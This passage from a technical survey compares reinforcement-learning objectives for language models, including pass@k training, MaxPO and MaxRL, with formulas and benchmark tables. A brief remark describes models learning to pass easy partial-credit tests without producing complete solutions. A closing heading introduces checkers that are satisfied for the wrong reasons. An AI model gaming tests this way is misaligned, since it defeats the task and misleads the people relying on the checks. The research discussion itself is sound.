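Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, had arrived at this baseline for the case where k equals n. The whole group is then the only set of k attempts, and an attempt's advantage is the best reward in the group minus the best reward among the other attempts. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1. If two succeed, both get 0, because the group would still have succeeded with only one of them.

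A group of eight attempts contains exactly one success with probability 8p(1 − p)^7, where p is the pass rate. This peaks at 39% when the pass rate is 1/8, and is 7% at a pass rate of 1% and 3% at 50%. Most groups therefore produce no update even at the best pass rate. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the rule moves weight to hard problems, stops penalising failures and shrinks the average update all at once. If it does better or worse than GRPO, an experimenter can't tell which change was responsible.

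The PKPO baseline leaves some avoidable noise too. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that its advantages are never negative, so their average in a group is positive unless they are all zero. Their method, MaxPO, subtracts a further baseline that leaves out two attempts at a time, which removes the hidden dependence that makes the ordinary average unsuitable. An attempt's advantage is then the average score of the sets that include it minus the average score of the sets of the same size that leave it out. These advantages always sum to zero within a group, and the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

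MaxPO's improvement over PKPO is largest on easy problems. With k = 2 and six of eight attempts correct, PKPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.071 and each wrong one 0. MaxPO gives them +0.012 and −0.036, which makes the sum of the squared advantages 89% smaller. When Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with MaxPO, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower than with PKPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO's pass@256 was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when k was very small.

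### Pass@k Training, and what the methods share

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO to reward sets of k attempts instead of single attempts. Its first version splits the attempts at a problem into non-overlapping sets of k. Each set gets the highest reward among its members, GRPO's formula turns the sets' rewards into advantages, and every member receives its set's advantage. This is simple but wasteful, because 32 attempts make only eight sets of four.

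The second version draws many overlapping sets at random from the same attempts and adds up each attempt's advantages. With 32 attempts it beat the first version, and it roughly matched the first version with 128. The third version skips the drawing and calculates the average over all possible sets. With R for the estimated pass@k of the group, a correct attempt gets

(1 − R) / √(R(1 − R)),

and a wrong attempt gets whatever makes the advantages sum to zero.

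For the group with two correct attempts out of eight, the methods assign these advantages:

| Method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| PKPO rewards without a baseline, k = 4 | +0.50 | +0.36 |
| PKPO with its baseline, k = 4 | +0.29 | 0 |
| MaxPO, k = 4 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Pass@k Training, k = 4 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| Tang and colleagues, k = 8 | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, MaxPO and Pass@k Training, a correct attempt gets three times the weight of a wrong one, with the opposite sign. The same ratio must hold in any method whose advantages sum to zero and depend only on whether an attempt passed. The three methods therefore differ only in how far each group moves the model, as RLOO and GRPO do. Takashiro and colleagues likewise note that their method and Chen's differ only in scale, so their gains over PKPO are evidence for both.

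Thrampoulidis and colleagues turn this observation into a general method. Any function F(p) that rises with the pass rate p can serve as the training objective, and its gradient is F′(p) × ∇p. To maximise it, a trainer estimates p from the group and multiplies GRPO's advantages by F′(p) × √(p(1 − p)). The method can also start from a rule for the advantages and find the objective that the rule maximises when there are many attempts per problem. GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√p), and Pass@k Training maximises (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k). Adjusting advantages by hand is therefore equivalent to choosing a new objective. Other objectives, such as MaxRL, fit the same scheme with different weights.

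Under the exact pass@4 objective, the gradient of a problem with a pass rate of 10% counts 729 times as much as that of a problem with a pass rate of 90%. Under Pass@k Training with k = 4, it counts about 15 times as much. Pass@k Training favors hard problems much less strongly than PKPO does because it divides by the standard deviation, a step Chen and colleagues took from GRPO.

### Partial credit

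The methods also work when the reward is a score instead of pass or fail. The goal becomes *max@k*, the expected best score among k attempts. To estimate it, PKPO sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The attempt in position i is the best member of C(i − 1, k − 1) sets of k attempts, so its score counts that many times in the average.

Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of their tests, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the best program has the higher score in three, the second-best in two and the third-best in one. The estimate of max@2 is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.72, compared with an average score of 0.53. With the baseline subtracted, each program's advantage is the sum of its margins over the programs it outscores, divided by six. From worst to best, the advantages are 0, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.25.

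Training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts leads it to take more risks. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a model that aims at a target number and misses by a random amount. The reward is the square of the resulting number up to 1, and zero above that. With one attempt, the best target is well below 1. As k grows, the best target moves closer to 1, because overshooting matters little if another attempt lands just below 1.

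Giving partial credit for each test passed also provides a signal when no program passes them all. But the model may learn to pass the easy tests without producing a complete solution, as in the Manufactoria experiment. Using the highest score from several attempts doesn't prevent this.

### What PKPO achieved

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 16 attempts per problem and repeating each run three times. The table gives the results for Gemma2-9B on MATH, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The row for k = 16 shows training with Tang and colleagues' rule, and the last row shows training with PPO and an entropy bonus.

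| Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| k = 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| k = 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| k = 16 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 44.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 20.9 | 26.1 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 44.0 |

Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered pass@1 by 1.5 points and raised pass@16 by 5.8 points. For each k up to 8, training for that k gave the best pass@k. Training for k = 16 did worse than training for k = 8, even on pass@16. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, since a group of 16 attempts contains only one set of 16 but 12,870 sets of eight.

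The drop in pass@1 was larger for Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems, where training for k = 8 lowered it from 67.4% to 63.6% and raised pass@16 from 72.8% to 79.3%. Small differences in these results deserve some caution, because each additional attempt must on average add less than the one before, yet the Llama model trained for k = 1 gained 0.07 points from its second attempt and 1.77 from the next two. Sampling noise could explain this discrepancy, which is small compared with the gains at 16 attempts.

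Models score higher on pass@16 after pass@k training than after ordinary training. The published results don't include scores from before training, so the difference could mean that pass@k training increased coverage or only that it reduced coverage less than ordinary training did.

#### Starting with a large k and lowering it

A trainer can change k during a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model to maximize pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and pass@1 after that. The final model had higher pass@k at every k above 1 than a model trained for pass@1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. They tried only this schedule, so the best time to switch is unknown.

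Chen and colleagues applied Pass@k Training to a model that had already gone through ordinary RLVR, and its pass@k rose without any loss of pass@1. After further training for pass@1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on the Enigmata puzzles.

Decugis and colleagues give some independent support for changing the objective over time. They compared many weightings on competitive programming problems and concluded that focusing on hard problems helps while a model is still exploring, and focusing on medium ones helps later. Their method adjusts the weights according to the model's recent entropy and pass rates. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting. This mechanism differs from lowering k, but the results also support moving from hard problems to medium ones.

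#### Tasks where ordinary training stalls

The most striking results come from the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples. Walder and Karkhanis trained on 80% of the tasks until progress stopped and tested on the rest:

| Model and goal | Training tasks solved at least once | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
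| Gemma2-9B, k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, k = 1 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, k = 4 | 87.2 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, k = 8 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

Training for pass@8 also improved pass@1, multiplying it by about nine for Llama and thirteen for Gemma. An entropy bonus raised pass@1 only to 8% for Llama and 4% for Gemma.

This is surprising because, if nearly every task has a very low pass rate, the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) is close to k for all of them, and the exact gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 point in almost the same direction. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that the pass@8 objective improves exploration. This is possibly because ordinary training keeps reinforcing the few tasks the model has already solved, which narrows the range of solutions it tries before it has solved the others, while pass@8 training soon gives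 the solved tasks little weight.

The comparison also varies the baseline along with k. Training for k = 1 diverged without a baseline that penalises failures, so those runs used one. The runs with larger k used the PKPO baseline, which never penalises failures. The missing penalties can't be the whole explanation, because training with Tang and colleagues' rule, which doesn't penalise failures either, reached a pass@1 of only 6% and 8%. A run with MaxPO's centred advantages at several values of k would better separate the effect of k from the effect of penalising failures.

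### Is pass@k only a diagnostic?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for examining a model but unsuitable as a training objective. On any single problem, its gradient is the pass@1 gradient times a positive number, so it adds no new search direction. If every attempt fails, the estimated gradient is zero, even though this is when a training signal is most needed. If the model nearly always succeeds, the gradient also approaches zero, and Yu considers the computation used to draw k attempts wasted.

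The mathematics is correct, but not all of it is a reason to reject the pass@k objective. Pass@1 training also gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so the missing signal is no reason to prefer pass@1. The objection about compute is weak because GRPO already draws a group of attempts for its baseline, and PKPO reuses that group. The vanishing gradient on easy problems is a disadvantage for anyone who cares about pass@1, although lowering k late in training restores the gradient.

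Yu's point about direction is stronger, because it undermines a common explanation of why these methods work. Chen and colleagues reason that a smart policy would maximise pass@k by generating k different solutions. But the attempts are independent samples from the same model, so the model can't coordinate them to try different approaches, and a model that always writes the same correct solution gets a perfect score.

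The objective preserves variety indirectly, by greatly slowing training on a problem once the model solves it often enough. In the earlier example of a problem with a common correct solution and a rare one, ordinary training removes most of the rare solution's probability after the pass rate reaches 70%. Exact pass@8 training follows the same path, but at a 70% pass rate its gradient is less than 0.2% as large. The model therefore stays near that point for a long time and keeps the rare solution. The same slowdown also delays further gains in the pass rate, which is part of the reason pass@1 is lower.

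Across problems, the changed weights alter the direction of the overall update. The differences between the rows of PKPO's results would be hard to explain otherwise. Yu recommends methods that explicitly reward exploration, which is reasonable when the aim is variety within a problem, but the entropy bonus that Walder and Karkhanis tested was less effective at raising pass@k than training for pass@k.

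### Why pass@1 can fall outright

Stopping early explains why a model gains less pass@1 than it could have, but not why pass@1 would fall below its starting value, since the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction on any single problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute such falls to the model weights that all problems share. An update that helps with one problem can hurt performance on another, and pass@k training gives hard problems most of the influence over updates.

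Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. A small update aimed at the hard problem raises its pass rate to 6% but lowers the easy problem's to 88%. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 47%. Pass@8 rises from 34% to 39% on the hard problem and stays near 100% on the easy one, so average pass@8 rises from 67% to 70%. Pass@8 training would favor this update because it gives almost no weight to the drop on the easy problem, which an equal weighting of the two pass rates would count.

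For each problem, Barakat and colleagues define an agreement score, the inner product between that problem's pass@1 gradient and the average pass@1 gradient. A negative score means that improving on the problem tends to lower average pass@1. The pass@k and pass@1 objectives conflict when the average score, weighted by k(1 − p)^(k−1), is negative, where p is the probability of solving the problem in one attempt. A larger k makes conflict more likely if the hard problems have negative scores.

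The team measured these scores for two distilled DeepSeek models on MATH problems, and the hard problems did tend to have negative scores. For the Qwen model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. However, the team left out every problem of medium difficulty and measured only the final hidden layer, so the conflict probably arises less often in an ordinary training set than these results suggest.

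Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs, updating a small set of added weights, and tested it on MATH-500 with 32 attempts per problem:

| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
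| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that the gradients point the same way, and a negative cosine means that a small step towards one goal moves away from the other. Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.7, each with a margin of about half a point. The gradients conflicted early and diverged further as pass@1 declined, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not include a matching run trained for pass@1, which would have shown how much this already heavily trained model could still improve.

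By contrast, Chen and colleagues reported no loss at all. Their method, Pass@k Training, weights problems very differently and still gives easy problems a meaningful share of the update, which may be enough to protect them. The type of task probably matters too, because on ARC-AGI-1 the models had few easy tasks for the hard ones to interfere with. The risk of interference therefore depends on the training set and the weighting. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking the agreement scores of the hard problems before training, choosing a moderate k, and limiting the largest weights or mixing in the pass@1 objective. Their experiments don't test these remedies.

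### When pass@k is the right goal

Pass@k suits tasks where a verifier is available when the model is in use, as well as during training, because something has to identify the attempt that worked. A proof assistant can accept the one valid proof among sixteen, and a test suite can identify a working program. Pass@1 alone is a poor guide for these uses because it can hide a loss of the variety that a search relies on, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns.

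Users have no verifier for most of the questions they ask a model. In mathematics, for example, the trainer has a stored answer but the user doesn't. Barakat and colleagues add that many services lack the time or budget for repeated attempts, and that even services that can make them often need a reliable first answer as a fallback. With Gemma2-9B on MATH, a user with a checker and 16 attempts would solve 48.4% of the problems after training for k = 8, compared with 42.6% after ordinary training. But a user who takes the first answer would get 20.7% right, down from 22.2% after ordinary training.

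Majority voting needs no checker, but it succeeds only when the correct answer is the model's most common one, and pass@k training does little to encourage this. A model with a pass rate of 30% has a pass@8 of 94%, but the correct answer loses the vote if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Partly for this reason, Tang and colleagues treat majority voting as a separate training objective.

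*SPIRAL* (2026) trains for a third kind of use, in which the model writes several attempts, then it or a second model reads them and produces a single answer. Only this final answer earns a reward, and the verifier is needed only during training. The attempts don't have to be correct as long as they help the model that combines them, so this objective can reward useful differences between attempts in a way that pass@k can't.

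Training on pass@k may be useful early in a run, when most problems are too hard for ordinary training to make progress, even if the goal is pass@1. The annealing experiment and the ARC-AGI-1 results both support this, but they come from the same paper and from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

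## How much should hard problems count?

Training for pass@k makes hard problems count for more than ordinary training does, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar but milder effect. Every objective determines how much an improvement on one problem counts relative to an improvement on another. Raising one problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% adds as much to average accuracy as raising another's from 50% to 51%. If the objective is the average logarithm of the pass rate, the first improvement counts 35 times as much as the second. Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (MaxRL), a 2026 method, uses the logarithm.

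### The weight function

When training maximises a function F(p) of each problem's pass rate p, the gradient for each problem is F′(p) × ∇p. The factor F′(p), called the *weight function* w(p), sets how strongly training acts on a problem at each pass rate.

For expected accuracy, F(p) is p, so the weight is always 1. For pass@k it is the familiar k(1 − p)^(k−1), and for log p it is 1/p. GRPO has to be worked out in reverse, because its designers chose the advantages and not an objective. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves

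∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The weight is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p).

| Objective | w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 2 arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 7.5 | 0.06 | under 10⁻¹² |
| Log-likelihood, log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO's weight is the only one in the table that rises again on easy problems. An improvement from 98% to 99% gets the same weight as one from 1% to 2%, and about four times the weight of one from 50% to 51%. These weights multiply ∇p, which tends to be small when the pass rate is near 0 or 1, so GRPO's gradient on a problem is still usually largest at middling pass rates.

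In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest that this rise may contribute to the loss of coverage when a training set has many easy problems. F-GRPO, which multiplies GRPO's advantages by a power of the share of failures, happens to test this idea. At the usual exponent of 0.5, this factor is √(1 − p) in large groups, which exactly cancels the rise and leaves a weight of 1/√p. F-GRPO's gains in pass@256 support the suggestion, although a lower learning rate achieved most of the same improvement on Qwen2.5-7B.

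### Small groups weaken the preference

GRPO reaches a weight of 10 at a 1% pass rate only with very large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate how much smaller the update is at realistic group sizes. With eight attempts and a pass rate of 5%, the average update is only 54% of its large-group size. Reaching 95% of that size would take 69 attempts, compared with 11 for a problem with a pass rate of 50%.

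By the same formula, GRPO's weight at a 1% pass rate with eight attempts is 2.6. Most groups contain no pass and contribute nothing. When a group contains one pass, that attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, regardless of the problem's pass rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation still has a noticeable effect on a real training set. Bay and Yearick estimate that problems with extreme pass rates in Big-Math contribute 24.7% of the total gradient with this division, compared with 13.9% without it.

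### Is there a correct weighting?

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the link between advantages and objectives doesn't require large groups. If a rule sets an attempt's advantage from its own result and how many other attempts in its group passed, the rule's average update is exactly the gradient of some function of p.

They also show how to start from a chosen smooth function F of the pass rate p and set advantages that approximately maximize it. In a group of G attempts, a correct attempt's advantage should exceed a wrong one's by F′(s/(G − 1)), where s is the number of passes among the other G − 1 attempts. For example, dividing the mean-centered rewards by their variance instead of their standard deviation makes F roughly the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

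Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. With only one problem, increasing any of them means increasing p. If the model is flexible enough to solve every problem, they all have the same optimum, a pass rate of 100% on every problem. Davis and Recht compare the debate between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is always better.

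This argument concerns where training would end if it reached the optimum. Real training stops while many problems are still unsolved, and all problems share the same model parameters, so the weighting can affect which ones the model learns to solve. Davis and Recht accept that the weighting may change the course of training and expect the best choice to depend on the context. The case for a particular weighting must therefore rest mainly on experiments.

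### MaxRL: training on the logarithm

Supervised learning usually maximises the log-probability of the correct answers, which is called maximum likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues argue that RLVR should do the same. They say researchers maximise expected reward instead because they can't differentiate through sampling, not because it is a better goal.

The logarithm expands into an infinite sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

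Each (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. The first term is p − 1, which is expected accuracy apart from a constant, so ordinary training uses only the first term. Taking the gradient of the whole sum gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Maximum likelihood therefore trains for every pass@k at once, with less weight on larger k. Unlike PKPO, it doesn't need the developer to choose a value of k. Stopping the sum after T terms gives a weight of

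(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p,

which is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

Davis and Recht object that log p is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if a question has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem with one correct result meets this condition if we treat the reasoning as a hidden step and only the final result as the answer, as Tajwar and colleagues do. For a programming task with many acceptable programs, the link to maximum likelihood is only an analogy.

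#### Dividing by the number of successes

REINFORCE adds up the directions that make each correct attempt more likely and divides by the number of attempts, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct attempts instead, which changes the effect of sampling more attempts.

Let D₊ be the average direction of the model's correct attempts. REINFORCE's average update is p × D₊, whatever the value of N. More attempts make the estimate less noisy but leave its target unchanged. MaxRL averages over the correct attempts alone, so its update is D₊ on average if the group contains at least one pass, and zero if it contains none. The overall average is

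pass@N × D₊.

At a pass rate of 1%, REINFORCE's average update is 0.01 × D₊ regardless of the number of attempts. MaxRL's is 0.15 × D₊ with 16 attempts and 0.72 × D₊ with 128. As the number of attempts N grows, MaxRL's average update approaches D₊, the gradient of log p. For finite N, it equals the gradient of the sum stopped after N terms, so changing N changes the objective as well as the noise.

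In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward to reduce noise, so the advantage is

(reward − group mean) / group mean.

The trainer skips groups with no passes, which reduces the number of terms from N to N − 1. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.25 = +3 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.25 = −1.

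| Correct attempts out of 8 | GRPO, correct / wrong | MaxRL, correct / wrong | Update size, GRPO | Update size, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7 / −1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3 / −1 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The last two columns show how far each group moves the model. GRPO's step is the same size after one pass as after seven. MaxRL's step is seven times larger after one pass than after seven, which makes a lone false pass on a hard problem more harmful.

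### What MaxRL achieved

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where a trainer can also maximise the likelihood directly. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right class. REINFORCE made almost no progress from the low initial pass rate, even with many attempts per image. With enough attempts, MaxRL closely matched direct maximum-likelihood training, which confirms that the approximation works in a case where each input has exactly one correct answer.

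#### Mazes and grade-school mathematics

The second test used a million mazes on a 17 × 17 grid, so training never had to repeat a maze. A transformer with about 3 million parameters learned the basics from worked examples and then trained for 9,000 reinforcement-learning steps, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. On 256 held-out mazes, MaxRL trained with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO trained with 128 at every k tested, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

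The weight functions predict this order. On very hard problems, where a group of N attempts rarely contains more than one pass, the weight is 1 for RLOO, √(N − 1) for GRPO and N − 1 for MaxRL. MaxRL's weight is therefore 3 with 4 attempts and 15 with 16, while GRPO's is about 11 with 128.

After training with GRPO or RLOO, the model's pass@k on mazes was almost the same as its pass@1, so repeated attempts barely helped. They still helped the MaxRL model a lot.

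In the third test, Tajwar and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a 360-million-parameter model, on the small GSM8K dataset for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO learned faster at first and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 epochs and was still improving at the end. GRPO and RLOO lost much of the base model's coverage, while MaxRL's coverage stayed above the base model's for a large part of the run. A developer limited to ten epochs, though, would have got a better pass@1 with GRPO or RLOO.

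#### Qwen3 models

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per batch and 16 attempts at each. The models were tested on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its coverage was higher than both the base model's and GRPO's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, whereas GRPO's pass@k fell behind at large k, as in earlier studies.

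With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same coverage. The upper figure may be less dramatic than it sounds, because where GRPO's curve is nearly flat, it needs many extra attempts to close even a small gap in coverage. Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage on AIME.

Some evidence from the training runs is less affected by these problems. With MaxRL, the model solved a larger share of the training problems at least once than it did with GRPO, and the gap persisted as training continued. Fewer groups of attempts therefore failed completely, so the model had more to learn from. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO pushed most problems' pass rates towards either 0 or 1, while MaxRL left them more spread out. These observations fit the idea that a model keeps more of its coverage when the objective gives enough weight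 to the problems it rarely solves.

#### Limits

MaxRL gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.1%, the log p objective gives a weight of 1,000, but all 16 attempts fail 98% of the time, so MaxRL's actual weight is about 15.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran every method *on-policy*, generating fresh attempts for every update. They leave to future work recipes that reuse attempts and tasks that take several turns. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and their longest language-model runs on a broad problem set lasted 1,000 steps, a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

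### Extending the logarithm to partial credit

MaxRL works only with pass/fail rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to scores between 0 and 1. Any threshold turns a score into a pass or a fail, so the extended method, TailRL, maximises the average of log P(score > threshold) over all thresholds. With pass/fail rewards, TailRL is identical to MaxRL.

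To compute the advantages, the trainer splits the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. In the earlier example, four programs pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of their tests. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 20%, three share the next 20 points, two share the 20 after that, and the best program alone gets the last 30. Their totals are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.52. After the trainer subtracts the mean, the best program has an advantage of +0.29 and the second-best has −0.01. With the raw scores, the second-best would have had an advantage of +0.08, so ordinary training would have reinforced it.

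TailRL learned to navigate mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. The clearest benefit came in a task that involved making programs run faster. GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program, which is safe but gives no speedup. The TailRL model's best program in 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster than the original. In a third task, finding the right place to click on a screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with at least 128 times fewer attempts.

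### Testing difficulty separately from everything else

Eight of MaxRL's ten authors also worked on TailRL, so TailRL's results are not an independent test of MaxRL. *Reinforce-Ada*, from another team, weights problems by 1/p too, but it also changes how many attempts each problem gets, which could explain its small gain over GRPO at a roughly equal budget.

Decugis and colleagues, at Meta, provide a more careful test of the general idea. They write every update as

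m₊ × D₊ − m₋ × D₋,

where D₋ is the average direction of the wrong attempts, and m₊ and m₋ are the total weights on successes and failures. Methods can then differ in three ways: which pass rates get the most weight, whether successes and failures get equal weight, and how large the update is overall.

For expected accuracy with the mean subtracted, successes and failures each get a weight of p(1 − p). For GRPO the weight is √(p(1 − p)), and for MaxRL it is 1 − p. Since successes and failures get equal weight in all three cases, MaxRL differs from the others only in the extra weight it gives hard problems and in the size of its updates.

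#### Update size

When training Qwen2.5-7B, Decugis and colleagues estimated that MaxRL's gradient was 2.82 times as large as that of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. MaxRL would need a learning rate about a third as high to take steps of the same size. If two methods share a learning rate, one could get a better result from larger steps instead of a better choice of problems, although optimizers such as AdamW remove part of the difference in step size.

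However, larger updates probably don't explain MaxRL's higher coverage. In Decugis and colleagues' runs, methods with larger gradients lost entropy faster, which would normally narrow a model's range of solutions.

#### The preference for hard problems

To isolate the effect of difficulty, the team tested balanced updates with weights proportional to p(1 − p)^α, scaled to have the same peak. With α = 1, this is ordinary accuracy training. In large groups, α = 2 corresponds to training for pass@2, and higher values favour harder problems even more. The team trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, then tested them on new programming problems and on AIME, which was unlike anything in this stage of training.

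Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@100. The last column shows FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy), the team's own method, which changes the weights during training.

| Model and test | Accuracy objective | α = 2 | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 / 62.5 | 40.3 / 66.0 | 40.7 / 68.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 44.5 / 83.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 24.6 / 68.3 | 26.6 / 64.9 | 28.6 / 68.3 |
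| 32B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 / 83.7 | 61.2 / 82.9 | 63.1 / 85.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 58.4 / 94.9 | 41.2 / 91.7 | 64.6 / 93.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 46.1 / 80.0 | 27.4 / 84.6 | 52.7 / 83.1 |

Favouring hard problems improved the smaller model's programming results at both one attempt and a hundred. It made little difference to the larger, 32-billion-parameter model on programming, but lowered its pass@1 on AIME by 17 to 19 points. That drop is well beyond the reported error margins on AIME, while most of the other differences are a few points, which is often within those margins. Favouring hard problems can therefore help a small model but hurt a larger one, at least on a subject outside its training set.

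Decugis and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between information and noise. The model may learn more from hard problems, but a group contains so few passes that each update is unreliable. If every problem were equally informative, the best weights would only offset the noise and would be proportional to p(1 − p), as in ordinary accuracy training. By the team's calculation, α = 3 is worthwhile only if a problem with a 25% pass rate carries at least 2.25 times as much signal as one with a 50% pass rate. The smaller model may have had more to learn from hard problems, which would fit the results.

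The 7-billion-parameter model did best when problems with pass rates between 30% and 50% got the most weight. MaxRL's weight peaks at lower pass rates, about 26% with 8 attempts, 17% with 16 and 4% with 128. Its peak is therefore only slightly below the range that Decugis and colleagues recommend when there are few attempts, but far below it when there are many.

This is consistent with the maze results, where MaxRL did well with large groups, because a larger group also reduces the noise on each hard problem. The paper tests the preference for hard problems but gives no accuracy scores for MaxRL, so it doesn't show how MaxRL would have ranked.

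#### Changing the weights during training

FADE sets α from the recent average pass rate. It uses α = 3 while the average is below a third, then gradually lowers α to 1 as the average rises to 60%. The training objective therefore starts close to pass@3 and ends as ordinary accuracy, much like in the PKPO run that lowered k partway through.

FADE also increases the weight on failures, by up to 3.3 times, when the model's entropy falls below a target. Decugis and colleagues found that giving extra weight to either successes or failures for the whole run harms training. Extra weight on successes makes entropy collapse faster. Extra weight on failures speeds up early learning, but the changes to the model's output layer then concentrate in a single direction, which mostly suppresses tokens that don't belong in code. Progress later stalls and coverage drops. FADE therefore waits until the model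 has explored for a while before adding weight to failures.

Of the methods in the table, FADE had the best pass@1 and pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6 for both models. Its advantage over a fixed weighting is less certain. On an older set of LiveCodeBench problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well with α fixed at 2, scoring 56.3% on pass@1 and 82.1% on pass@100, compared with 56.1% and 82.0% for FADE.

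## What happens when the checker is wrong, or is satisfied for the wrong reasons?

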